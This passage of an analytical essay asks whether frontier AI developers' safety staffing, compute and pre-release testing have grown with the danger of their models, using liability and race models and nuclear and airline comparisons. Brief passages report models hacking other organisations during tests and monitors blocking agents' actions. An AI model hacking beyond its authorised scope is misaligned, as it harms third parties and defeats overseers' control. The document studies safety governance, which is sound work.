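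The incentive to take care also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Shavell shows that negligence can give a company with limited assets a stronger incentive, because meeting the standard frees it from liability. If courts required the full $944 million of care in the $1 trillion example, any company with at least about $368 billion to lose would comply. A company with only $100 billion to lose would choose to be negligent, because spending $612 million on care and facing $144 million in expected damages would cost it $756 million in total, less than complying.

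How close real developers are to this limit depends on their finances. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a firm that insures AI, asked which developers a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt. He took that figure as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would survive, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. The smaller startups would probably fail. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money, unless the disaster had scared investors away.

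Trout used figures from mid-2025. The biggest startups have grown much larger since then, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX, so $20 billion would be less of a threat to them today. But $20 billion is a fiftieth of the damage in the $1 trillion example.

### The company acts on the danger it perceives

A developer can only estimate *L* and *p*₀, so its spending depends on those estimates. Suppose the true damage is $1 trillion, all of which the company would have to pay, but its managers think it is $10 billion. They spend $279 million and believe the remaining expected loss is $144 million, when it is actually $14.4 billion. In this model, underestimating either the damage or the initial chance of failure by any factor multiplies the remaining expected loss by the same factor.

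Overestimating the possible damage costs a company less than underestimating it. A company that thinks the damage is ten times what it really is spends an extra $332 million to prevent only $130 million of expected loss, a net waste of $202 million. Underestimating the damage by the same factor costs a net $966 million. A company that is unsure should therefore lean towards the higher estimate.

Developers may instead underestimate the danger. Trout lists overconfidence, availability bias and the winner's curse as problems of a young industry with many startups. Availability bias is the tendency to judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and there has been no AI catastrophe to recall. The winner's curse comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the prize most. Similarly, if several developers with similar models each estimate the danger,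 the first to launch is likely to be the one with the lowest estimate, even when the average estimate is right.

OpenAI's sycophantic update was a small example of a developer underestimating the possible damage, since the company had not realised how many people relied on ChatGPT for personal advice. A worrying test result can raise a developer's estimate of the damage, and with it safety spending, before anyone is hurt. Even a purely selfish company can therefore take precautions early, but only if it looks for bad news and believes what it finds.

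### Racing against rivals

The discussion so far has assumed a developer without rivals. With rivals, safety has another drawback, because time and computing power used for precautions may let someone else get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

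Unlike a lone company, the teams also care who wins. The model represents this with a number for enmity. At 0, a team does not mind if a rival succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses the following level of safety, up to the maximum of 1:

safety = μ ÷ (number of teams × enmity)

A team has more reason to reduce safety when it has more rivals. A small reduction improves its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but does damage only if the team would have won anyway, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows.

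The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows its position can cut safety by exactly as much as it needs to. When everyone's ability is public, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is, so a close race is very dangerous. More teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it if teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

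This model leaves out harm to outsiders. It represents the stakes through enmity, which is how much a team minds losing relative to how much it would mind a disaster. If a disaster becomes twice as bad for the teams themselves while losing is no worse, enmity falls by half. Five teams that know nothing would then raise their safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. Private stakes can therefore make a developer more careful in both the race model and Shavell's.

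*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies the result about information. In the 2013 model the smallest lead guarantees victory, whereas in this one a lead only improves the odds. Teams that learn about each other may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically reduce safety. Unless small leads are very valuable, the first effect is larger, and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. The model also becomes more dangerous when the losers' precautions matter a lot, which seems realistic for AI because the second-best developer releases its models too. The journal version notes that a competitor who overestimates a rival may invest too much in capability. A developer's spending therefore depends on how strong it thinks its rivals are as well as on how dangerous it thinks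 its model is.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the model most favourable to the scaling claim, because greater danger makes its selfish firms more careful. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can strike and permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing regardless no longer pays, and the firms can keep to a safe pace without government intervention.

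In a middle range of risk, however, the firms may either race or hold back. Both can be better off if they both hold back, but neither can achieve this alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader who slows down for a while against a rival that always races ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Secrecy makes cooperation harder, because a firm that hides its newest model can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a disaster ruins both firms, so the prospect of one that killed many bystanders but left the firms in business would not slow them down.

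*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It models three developers who share the risk of a catastrophe. Each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and each is more likely to become the commercial leader if it arrives early. They get through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they could agree on a common speed that maximised their joint profit, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. Without an agreement, the chance is 53% with two developers and 81% with four.

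These inputs are illustrative, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the three developers would race at the speed he had assumed, so the results cannot show how hard real companies are racing. They are more useful for showing how a race changes the benefit of extra safety effort. When Gan makes every developer raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%, partly because the developers respond by racing faster.

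*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence on how people behave in such races. Participants who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their behavior. Company executives, who have lawyers and a board, may behave differently from people playing a simple game, but the finding suggests that developers that are losing may be the greater concern. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical model of competing states, however, a laggard that is not very capable avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

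### What could raise the developer's own stakes

Carlsmith's point about decision-makers' own lives is the most natural reply to the judgment-proof problem, since bankruptcy can limit a developer's financial losses but cannot protect its executives from dying in a pandemic. The point is weaker for smaller catastrophes. A disaster that killed 1% of humanity would kill about 80 million people, but an executive's own chance of dying in it would be about 1%. Self-preservation becomes a powerful motive only when a disaster might kill a large share of the population and the executive believes that it could. An executive who expects a rival to build the same system anyway may also conclude that holding back would not save anyone.

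Staff have power over these companies. Trout points out that California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and that much of a startup's value is in its people. More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in November 2023 after the board of its nonprofit arm tried to remove chief executive Sam Altman. But they were defending Altman, and employees who own shares also profit if their company wins the race.

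A business will drop a model that leaks its data or gives its clients wrong answers, so the market already rewards developers for preventing failures that hurt their customers. Trout sees much less market discipline when the victims are outsiders. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a chatbot helped to start may never have been a customer, and the chatbot's customers may have been satisfied with it.

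Insurers could in principle make developers pay for risk before any harm occurs, by charging careless companies more. But insurers now mostly avoid the largest risks. Trout expects existing policies to exclude losses from war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and to cap the payout on any single claim. He concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

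A government could require developers to buy more insurance, but that might make them less careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken it when they cannot. In his earlier article, he imagines a utility worth $200 million that has to carry a $1 billion policy. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its workers, the utility may stop paying for good training, since it no longer has its own money at risk. An AI insurer could count a developer's safety staff, but it would have no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate how much those staff reduce the danger. To try to get round this, Trout proposes that a few major developers insure their catastrophic risks through one specialised insurer, ideally one that they own together.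 Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch the others.

Courts and regulators can also act directly. Shavell notes that safety rules work even on a company with no money, provided the regulator knows what to require. He adds that the threat of prison can deter people who would otherwise risk only their company's assets. Both remedies use the law to raise the stakes for the developer instead of relying on it to become more careful by itself.

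### Nuclear power: capped liability and a shared reputation

Nuclear power is a useful test because lawmakers deliberately limited what an operator could lose. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) recounts that in the 1950s private companies would not build reactors without protection from claims that might exceed everything they owned. The United States responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the cap limits compensation but not the harm an accident can do.

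In Shavell's model, operators with capped liability take too little care unless something else makes them. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year American utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect its members' plants. The law still capped the utilities' liability, but they had seen that one operator's accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country, so each had a reason to care about the weakest operator's safety. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to similarly damage the whole AI industry's reputation.

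This episode supports the claim that safety effort grows with what a company itself stands to lose, which can evidently be much more than its legal liability. But the utilities had known for decades that a meltdown could be a disaster, and they created the institute only after one had begun. Federal regulators also tightened their rules after the accident, so it is hard to say how much of any later improvement came from self-policing.

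Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), uses the nuclear system as a model for AI. He proposes making developers liable for catastrophes regardless of fault, up to a cap, and requiring them to carry insurance. A company's solvency already limits what it can pay, so a legal cap well above that level, backed by insurance, would increase what victims could recover. He also thinks that spending on safety against rare, extreme losses probably responds only weakly to a higher cap. The model of care implies the same thing, because safety spending in it grows with the logarithm of liability. Raising a developer's liability from $100 billion to $1 trillion adds only $332 million of safety spending.

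The comparison with AI has several weak points. A meltdown destroys the operator's own expensive reactor, while a developer whose model helps someone make a weapon still has the model. American utilities in 1979 mostly served their own territories, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers to each other, whereas AI developers compete for the same users. A reactor accident also happens in one place, under one operator, while *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that insurers and developers may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". Three Mile Island was frightening, but the nuclear industry survived it and had the chance to reform. A first AI catastrophe might be much worse.

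### Airlines: what money and competition do to safety

Airlines offer better statistics because crashes are rare but there are enough of them to count. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin in the previous year, allowing for factors such as flight length and general improvements over time. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with an accident rate about 7.4% lower. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

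The link also appeared when Rose compared each airline with itself in better and worse years, so it does not simply reflect some airlines having managers who are good at both profit and safety. It seemed strongest among the smaller airlines in her sample, while profit had no clear effect on accidents at the largest. Rose suggests that large airlines may be able to borrow more easily in a bad year, or that the safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), may supervise them more closely.

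This is roughly what Shavell's model implies, since a company near bankruptcy has less to lose from an accident. However, Rose's data could not separate that explanation from a simple shortage of cash. A later study by Madsen, publicised by Brigham Young University (BYU), also found that money affects safety, but it differed from Rose's on which airlines are in danger. It examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were either far above or far below their targets. For every 10% that an airline's performance deviated from its goal, an accident became 7% less likely. An airline just short of its target may be the most tempted to save on safety, because a small saving could be enough to reach it.

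Airlines also provide a check on the race models. In 1978 the United States stopped controlling fares and routes, and competition increased sharply. Rose found no increase in accident risk after deregulation, as there should have been if competition always eroded safety. *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reports that fatal accidents fell from an average of 6.3 a year before deregulation to 3.8 afterwards. Better technology explains some of that fall. Congress had also deregulated only the business side of the industry, and the FAA kept setting and enforcing safety rules. The evidence therefore shows that companies can compete hard without becoming less safe when a regulator sets a minimum safety standard for all of them.

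Frontier developers have had no equivalent of that long-established minimum. Airlines have other incentives to prevent crashes, because their pilots die in the same crashes as their passengers, and most victims are customers, whose relatives and fellow travellers can take their business elsewhere. A crash also shocks the public, but the industry survives it and can study it. Rose could detect a change of a few per cent in accident rates because she had 30 years of accident data. A developer would have no such record when choosing how much effort to put into preventing an AI failure on the scale of a pandemic.

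## Have safety staff and computing power grown along with the models' abilities?

Economic theory predicts that a developer's safety budget will grow as its models become more dangerous, but more slowly than the danger. An ideal test would compare each developer's safety staff and safety computing power with its total staff and computing power for every year since 2022. Developers keep most of these figures private, so the available evidence consists of outside estimates, former employees' recollections and a few numbers that companies chose to release.

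### Counting the staff

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the leading developers how many people they had working on safety, and they would not tell her. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) instead gives an outside estimate that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%, worked full time on AI safety.

The column, which Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, describes how Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work. The firm defined this work broadly, including aligning models with human values, keeping the models secure, and trying to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also looked at people with vague titles such as "member of technical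 staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws.

Such a count can be too high or too low. It may include bug hunters, who are hardly full-time staff, and miss engineers who do only safety work but have vague titles and sparse LinkedIn profiles. Part-time safety work is even harder to count. The training that teaches a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests also makes it more helpful, so the same engineer may work on both safety and the product.

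OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, and again declined to give their own. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, because safety work is part of all its key teams. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company can check it. The 3.4% estimate is too uncertain to be given to a decimal place, but even if the true total were twice as high, safety staff would still be less than 7% of the four companies' employees.

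For 2024 there is a figure from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI that April. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on the safety of future AGI, and that only about 16 were left by August. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on Olson's column, breaks down part of her total. Together with the earlier reporting on xAI, that gives the following:

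| Developer | Date | Safety staff | Scope of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Start of 2024 | About 30 | Safety of future AGI |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | About 16 | Safety of future AGI |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 200 | Any safety-related work |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | 119 | Any safety-related work |
| Google DeepMind | March 2026 | About 50, by subtraction | Any safety-related work |
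| xAI | Most of 2025 | Two or three | The AI safety team |
| xAI | March 2026 | Two or three | Any safety-related work |

Olson's estimate leaves out Meta. OpenAI's apparent rise from 16 to 200 is mostly due to different definitions. Kokotajlo counted specialists in the control of very advanced AI, while Glass.ai counted everyone from those specialists to security engineers. Only Kokotajlo's two figures show a change under a single definition, and they fell by nearly half in a year when OpenAI's models were getting stronger. xAI's safety team appears to have stayed tiny.

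### OpenAI's dissolved teams

Most of the people Kokotajlo was describing were assigned to work out how to control AI far smarter than people. OpenAI set up a Superalignment team for this in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised the work 20% of its computing power. That is still the most specific public promise of safety effort by any developer.

OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement, to be used over four years. This amount was fixed, so it would not grow with OpenAI's total. OpenAI's spending on computing power is rising about threefold a year, according to *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. Three years of such growth would make the total 27 times as large, and the promised amount would then be about 0.7% of it. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise even as the share of its computing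 power covered by the promise fell sharply.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. More researchers left over the following months, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

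Kokotajlo is a committed critic, and he said he could not speak for everyone who left. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". It had set up a committee to advise on critical safety decisions and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. Kokotajlo said that some members of the dissolved team had moved to other teams where they could continue similar work, so OpenAI did not abandon the research when it abolished the team. But outsiders can ask whether a named team received its promised budget, which is harder to do for individuals scattered around a company.

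Some of the staff who left OpenAI also kept working on safety at a competitor. Leike went to Anthropic, which Fortune (2024) described as the main beneficiary of such moves. The industry's total safety effort may therefore have fallen much less than OpenAI's. This is somewhat reassuring if Anthropic's safety research reaches every developer, but less so if the developer that loses its most worried staff goes on to build the most dangerous model.

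OpenAI dissolved another team, Mission Alignment, in early 2026. Despite the similar name, the team had little in common with Superalignment. OpenAI created it in September 2024 to promote the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone, and it had seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI moved all seven to other teams and gave the leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. TechCrunch, in a passage quoted on the website Ftrain, described the team's job as communicating the mission to the public and to OpenAI's own employees. The closure may reflect the company's priorities, but it is a very weak measure of technical safety effort.

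Headcounts also don't measure how much influence safety staff have. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. He thinks the company fixes problems only when they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Mrinank Sharma, who ran Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026 and complained of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", Mint reported.

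### Job openings and publications

Job postings give a rough idea of where a company wants to grow. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) categorized the open positions at leading developers in early March 2026 for Epoch AI, in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* Over the previous year, sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research roles of every kind made up 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's.

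Denain and Hutcheson don't count safety jobs separately, but their figures imply an upper limit on OpenAI's listings for safety researchers. They report that 21 chip design jobs made up 3% of OpenAI's listings, which implies roughly 700 listings in total. About 50 of those would have been in research and about 200 in sales. Even if every research job had been a safety job, OpenAI would have been advertising for four salespeople for each safety researcher. Other safety jobs may be listed under engineering, security or policy. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that one listing can lead to ten hires or none.

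Safety's share of job openings probably fell as sales hiring grew. Jobs outside sales dropped from 83% to 69% of openings at Anthropic and from 82% to 72% at OpenAI, so safety could have kept its share only by growing faster than the other non-sales work. I would not call this neglect, because a company with a popular product needs people to sell it, and a new salesperson doesn't make the model more dangerous. It is fairer to compare safety staff with the people who make models more capable. If those people were a quarter of the 11,000 employees in Olson's estimate, for instance, there would be about one safety worker for every seven of them, which gives a very different impression from 3.4% of all staff. The public figures don't show how close that ratio is to the real one.

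Published research may offer a longer data series. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 research posts by OpenAI from 2016 to 2025, 86 by Anthropic from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. He had a language model judge from each title whether the work concerned safety, then fitted a trend for each company. The share of safety work rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke thought the rise at OpenAI was what to expect from a rational company whose models were becoming more powerful, which is roughly the claim that safety effort scales with the stakes.

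Readers quickly pointed out why these trends are weak evidence. Anthropic puts many of its safety papers on a separate website that Finke's program did not search. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science unrelated to chatbots, which makes its safety share look small. The most serious problem is that developers rarely publish the research that improves their best models. If a company stopped publishing that research, safety's share of its publications would jump even if it did no more safety work. Finke himself called the link between his measure and real effort dubious, and recommended the AI Safety Index, which grades developers' practices, as a better guide.

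### Computing power

In September 2026 Anthropic released previously missing data on how a developer divides its computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report this division, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own. In the week of 13 to 20 July, 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety, including alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

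One week cannot show a trend, and Anthropic chose the week, but spending figures allow a rough comparison with 2023. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power that year, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. If only a fifth of that went to research and development, with the rest serving customers, safety's 6% share of research and development computing would be worth about $480 million a year, which is more than Anthropic spent on all computing power in 2023. Unless research and development took an even smaller part, the company must be spending more on safety computing than it did three years ago.

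Anthropic's absolute safety effort has risen, probably by a great deal. Whether its relative effort has risen depends on safety's share of research computing in 2023, which Anthropic has not given. If the share was also 6% then, safety computing has kept pace with the rest of research, but if it was 15%, safety has lost more than half its share during the period when the models became most dangerous.

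Safety work is hard to separate from capability work here too, because a test that reveals a model's weaknesses helps both people trying to make it safer and people trying to make it more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, expect companies to relabel their work if limits depend on the label, so they would count doubtful cases as capability work. Anthropic's 6% might shrink under that rule. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regular disclosures that an independent auditor would verify. A few years of these disclosures would answer most of the questions that we can only guess at today.

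Developers also use computing power for safety work other than research. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that new monitoring has added about 20% to OpenAI's computing load since August 2026. A figure for research alone would leave this out.

### Growth compared with what?

Whether safety staff have kept up depends heavily on what they are compared with. They have almost certainly grown more slowly than computing power. Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown about fourfold a year, or roughly 40-fold between mid-2023 and March 2026. If its safety staff had grown as fast and reached 119 by March 2026, the company would have had only three in mid-2023. Even if the true figure in March was 400, it would have had about ten. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to build a company more focused on safety, so it surely had more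 than that.

This is a harsh standard, because developers have generally been buying computers much faster than they hire people. Revenue is an even harsher standard over short periods. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, and no company could sensibly triple a specialist team in four months. But with revenue growing that fast, a shortage of money was becoming a poor excuse for not expanding safety work.

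Total staff is the fairest of the three. OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). If Glass.ai's estimate is right, OpenAI had about 200 safety staff out of somewhat more than 4,000, or just under 5%. It would have to add nearly 200 more within nine months just to keep that share.

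The best evidence for the scaling claim came at the end of November 2026. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and had announced that it was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. The first group came mainly from the teams that train and run the models. Such transfers raise relative safety effort in two ways, by adding safety staff and by taking staff away from other work. The two moves would more than double Anthropic's safety staff if Glass.ai's figure of 119 was right, but would add about a third if the company had 400 such people in March.

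Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that AI is passing human abilities in one area after another and that developers need to slow down enough to handle it safely. By his account, the change was made in anticipation of risk, which is what the rebuttal needs. But the change came four months after Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into other organisations during tests, and it is hard to believe that this had no influence.

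The stakes had also been rising quickly. METR found in November that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). When development doubles in speed, a safety team must double in size just to keep the same number of working hours per advance. On a generous reading of the numbers, Anthropic's 2026 safety effort therefore rose roughly in proportion. OpenAI's 2024 figures contradict even the weakest version of the claim for the specialists they cover, and its 2026 figure does not establish whether the company has since made up the loss. xAI's staffing shows no sign of a response to the rising stakes.

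### Could a small team be enough?

A defender of the developers can object that safety work does not need to grow in proportion. A company can adapt an existing filter for questions about pathogens, or a good test, to the next model at a fraction of the original cost. Under the economic model of care, safety's share can also fall without the developer neglecting safety.

AI can also do some of the work itself. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it can finish most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Safety seems to benefit more than other research. Infobae reports that it received 12% of the computing power in work led by AI agents, twice its share of research computing overall. This is probably partly because safety research seldom needs the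 huge training runs that dominate other research. Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, a number that a team of human engineers would have struggled to find. Mathur reports that Amodei presented this as typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry.

This objection is correct that headcounts will become a worse measure of safety effort as AI does more of the work. But it offers limited reassurance, because the same tools speed up the researchers who make models more capable. Automation helps safety catch up only if it speeds up safety work more than capabilities work. Reusing tests also has limits, because a test designed for a chatbot may miss what an agent does over several days of unsupervised work.

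Automation also creates new safety work. Anthropic examined more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal systems. Its monitors blocked one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions, which came to more than 21,000 blocked actions out of more than a billion decisions. Software can sort through most of them, but someone still has to judge whether it is sorting them correctly. This is harder if the monitor is an AI with faults similar to those of the agents it watches.

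Anthropic estimates that AI already does large parts of more than 90% of its research, so it is in a good position to know how far reuse and automation can replace people. It still decided that its safety projects needed more than 100 additional employees.

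## Do models get more or less testing before release than they used to?

Pre-release testing is easier to observe than staffing, because developers let outsiders do some of it and those outsiders can say how long they had. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time sharply. *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) reports that eight people, some from OpenAI and some from outside organisations, said they had "just days" to evaluate new models, when they would normally have expected several months. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that they also described less thorough work with fewer resources.

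The usual comparison is with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 after six months of testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months, so a test lasting a few days would probably have missed them.

Another person, who was then testing OpenAI's o3 model, told the newspaper that safety testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important. This contradicts the scaling claim. If the possible damage grew between 2023 and 2025 while testing shrank, the scaling figure for testing is negative. In Shavell's model of a lone company, care grows slowly but does not fall. It can fall in the race models, and according to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep up with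 Meta, Google and xAI.

The remark comes from one anonymous person involved in one company's tests, and starting the comparison with GPT-4 makes earlier testing look more extensive than it was. OpenAI described those six months as time spent making the model safer, so not all of it was testing. Microsoft also released the model in Bing about five weeks before OpenAI released it.

### How long testers have had

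The first report of compressed testing came in July 2024, when The Washington Post wrote that OpenAI had fitted GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In February 2025, METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release.

METR had longer to test o3, with OpenAI reporting 15 days of work in the system card for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. METR still wrote that it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It had used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps, and it expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

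The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, includes a survey of developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai returned the survey, but xAI did not. One question asked for the longest continuous access that any outside tester had to the company's best model before its release. Two companies answered that question, and both chose "more than two weeks" rather than the next option, more than three weeks.

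OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with the model in September 2026 and could send requests in bulk on only two of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also had limited time and did not finish its planned tests.

| Model | Released | Who tested | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
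| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI and outside testers | About six months | The Decoder |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI | About a week | Washington Post |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | A week | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | OpenAI staff and outside testers | "Just days" | Financial Times, in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days | OpenAI |
| Two developers' best models | By mid-2026 | The outsider with the longest access | Two to three weeks | Future of Life Institute |
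| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | "Limited", no figure | OpenAI |

An external tester's three days may fall within months of internal testing, so comparing them with GPT-4's six months exaggerates the drop. A fairer comparison is between external testers, who had between a few days and about three weeks in 2025 and 2026, with no sign of an increase. Over the same period, the models became much more dangerous by OpenAI's own measure. OpenAI judged that o3 did not reach the "High" threshold in any of the three dangers it tracked, while Astra reached the higher "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. If testing time had scaled with the stakes, Astra's testers would have had far longer than o3's.

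Outside evaluators also limit testing time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because METR lacked capacity and partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. In 2025, METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen and spent roughly one workday per model drawing out their abilities, even though the models were already public and there was no launch deadline to meet.

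### The developers' reply

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company also defended testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, saying they were nearly identical to the finished product.

The strongest defence of short pre-launch testing is that most testing now happens earlier. A developer can run the same automated tests on successive checkpoints, so when the model is finished it already has weeks or months of results from very similar versions, and testers only have to confirm them in the last few days. Releases have also become smaller and more frequent. GPT-4 was a big jump from its predecessor, whereas a model that differs slightly from one already in wide use gives testers less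 new material to examine. Google DeepMind reasons this way. It told the Future of Life Institute that, for the purposes of its safety framework, its last "new" flagship was Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had a full risk report, and not the later Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This is a good defence of minor updates. A company that releases six a year and tests each for two weeks does twelve weeks of testing a year, far more than "just days" suggests. But several small updates can add up to a large change that nobody has tested as a whole.

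The defence is also weak for Astra, which was a substantial update. Irregular, a security company, tested it on 226 problems that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had published its evaluation of Sol only ten weeks before Astra's release.

### Which tests can a developer speed up?

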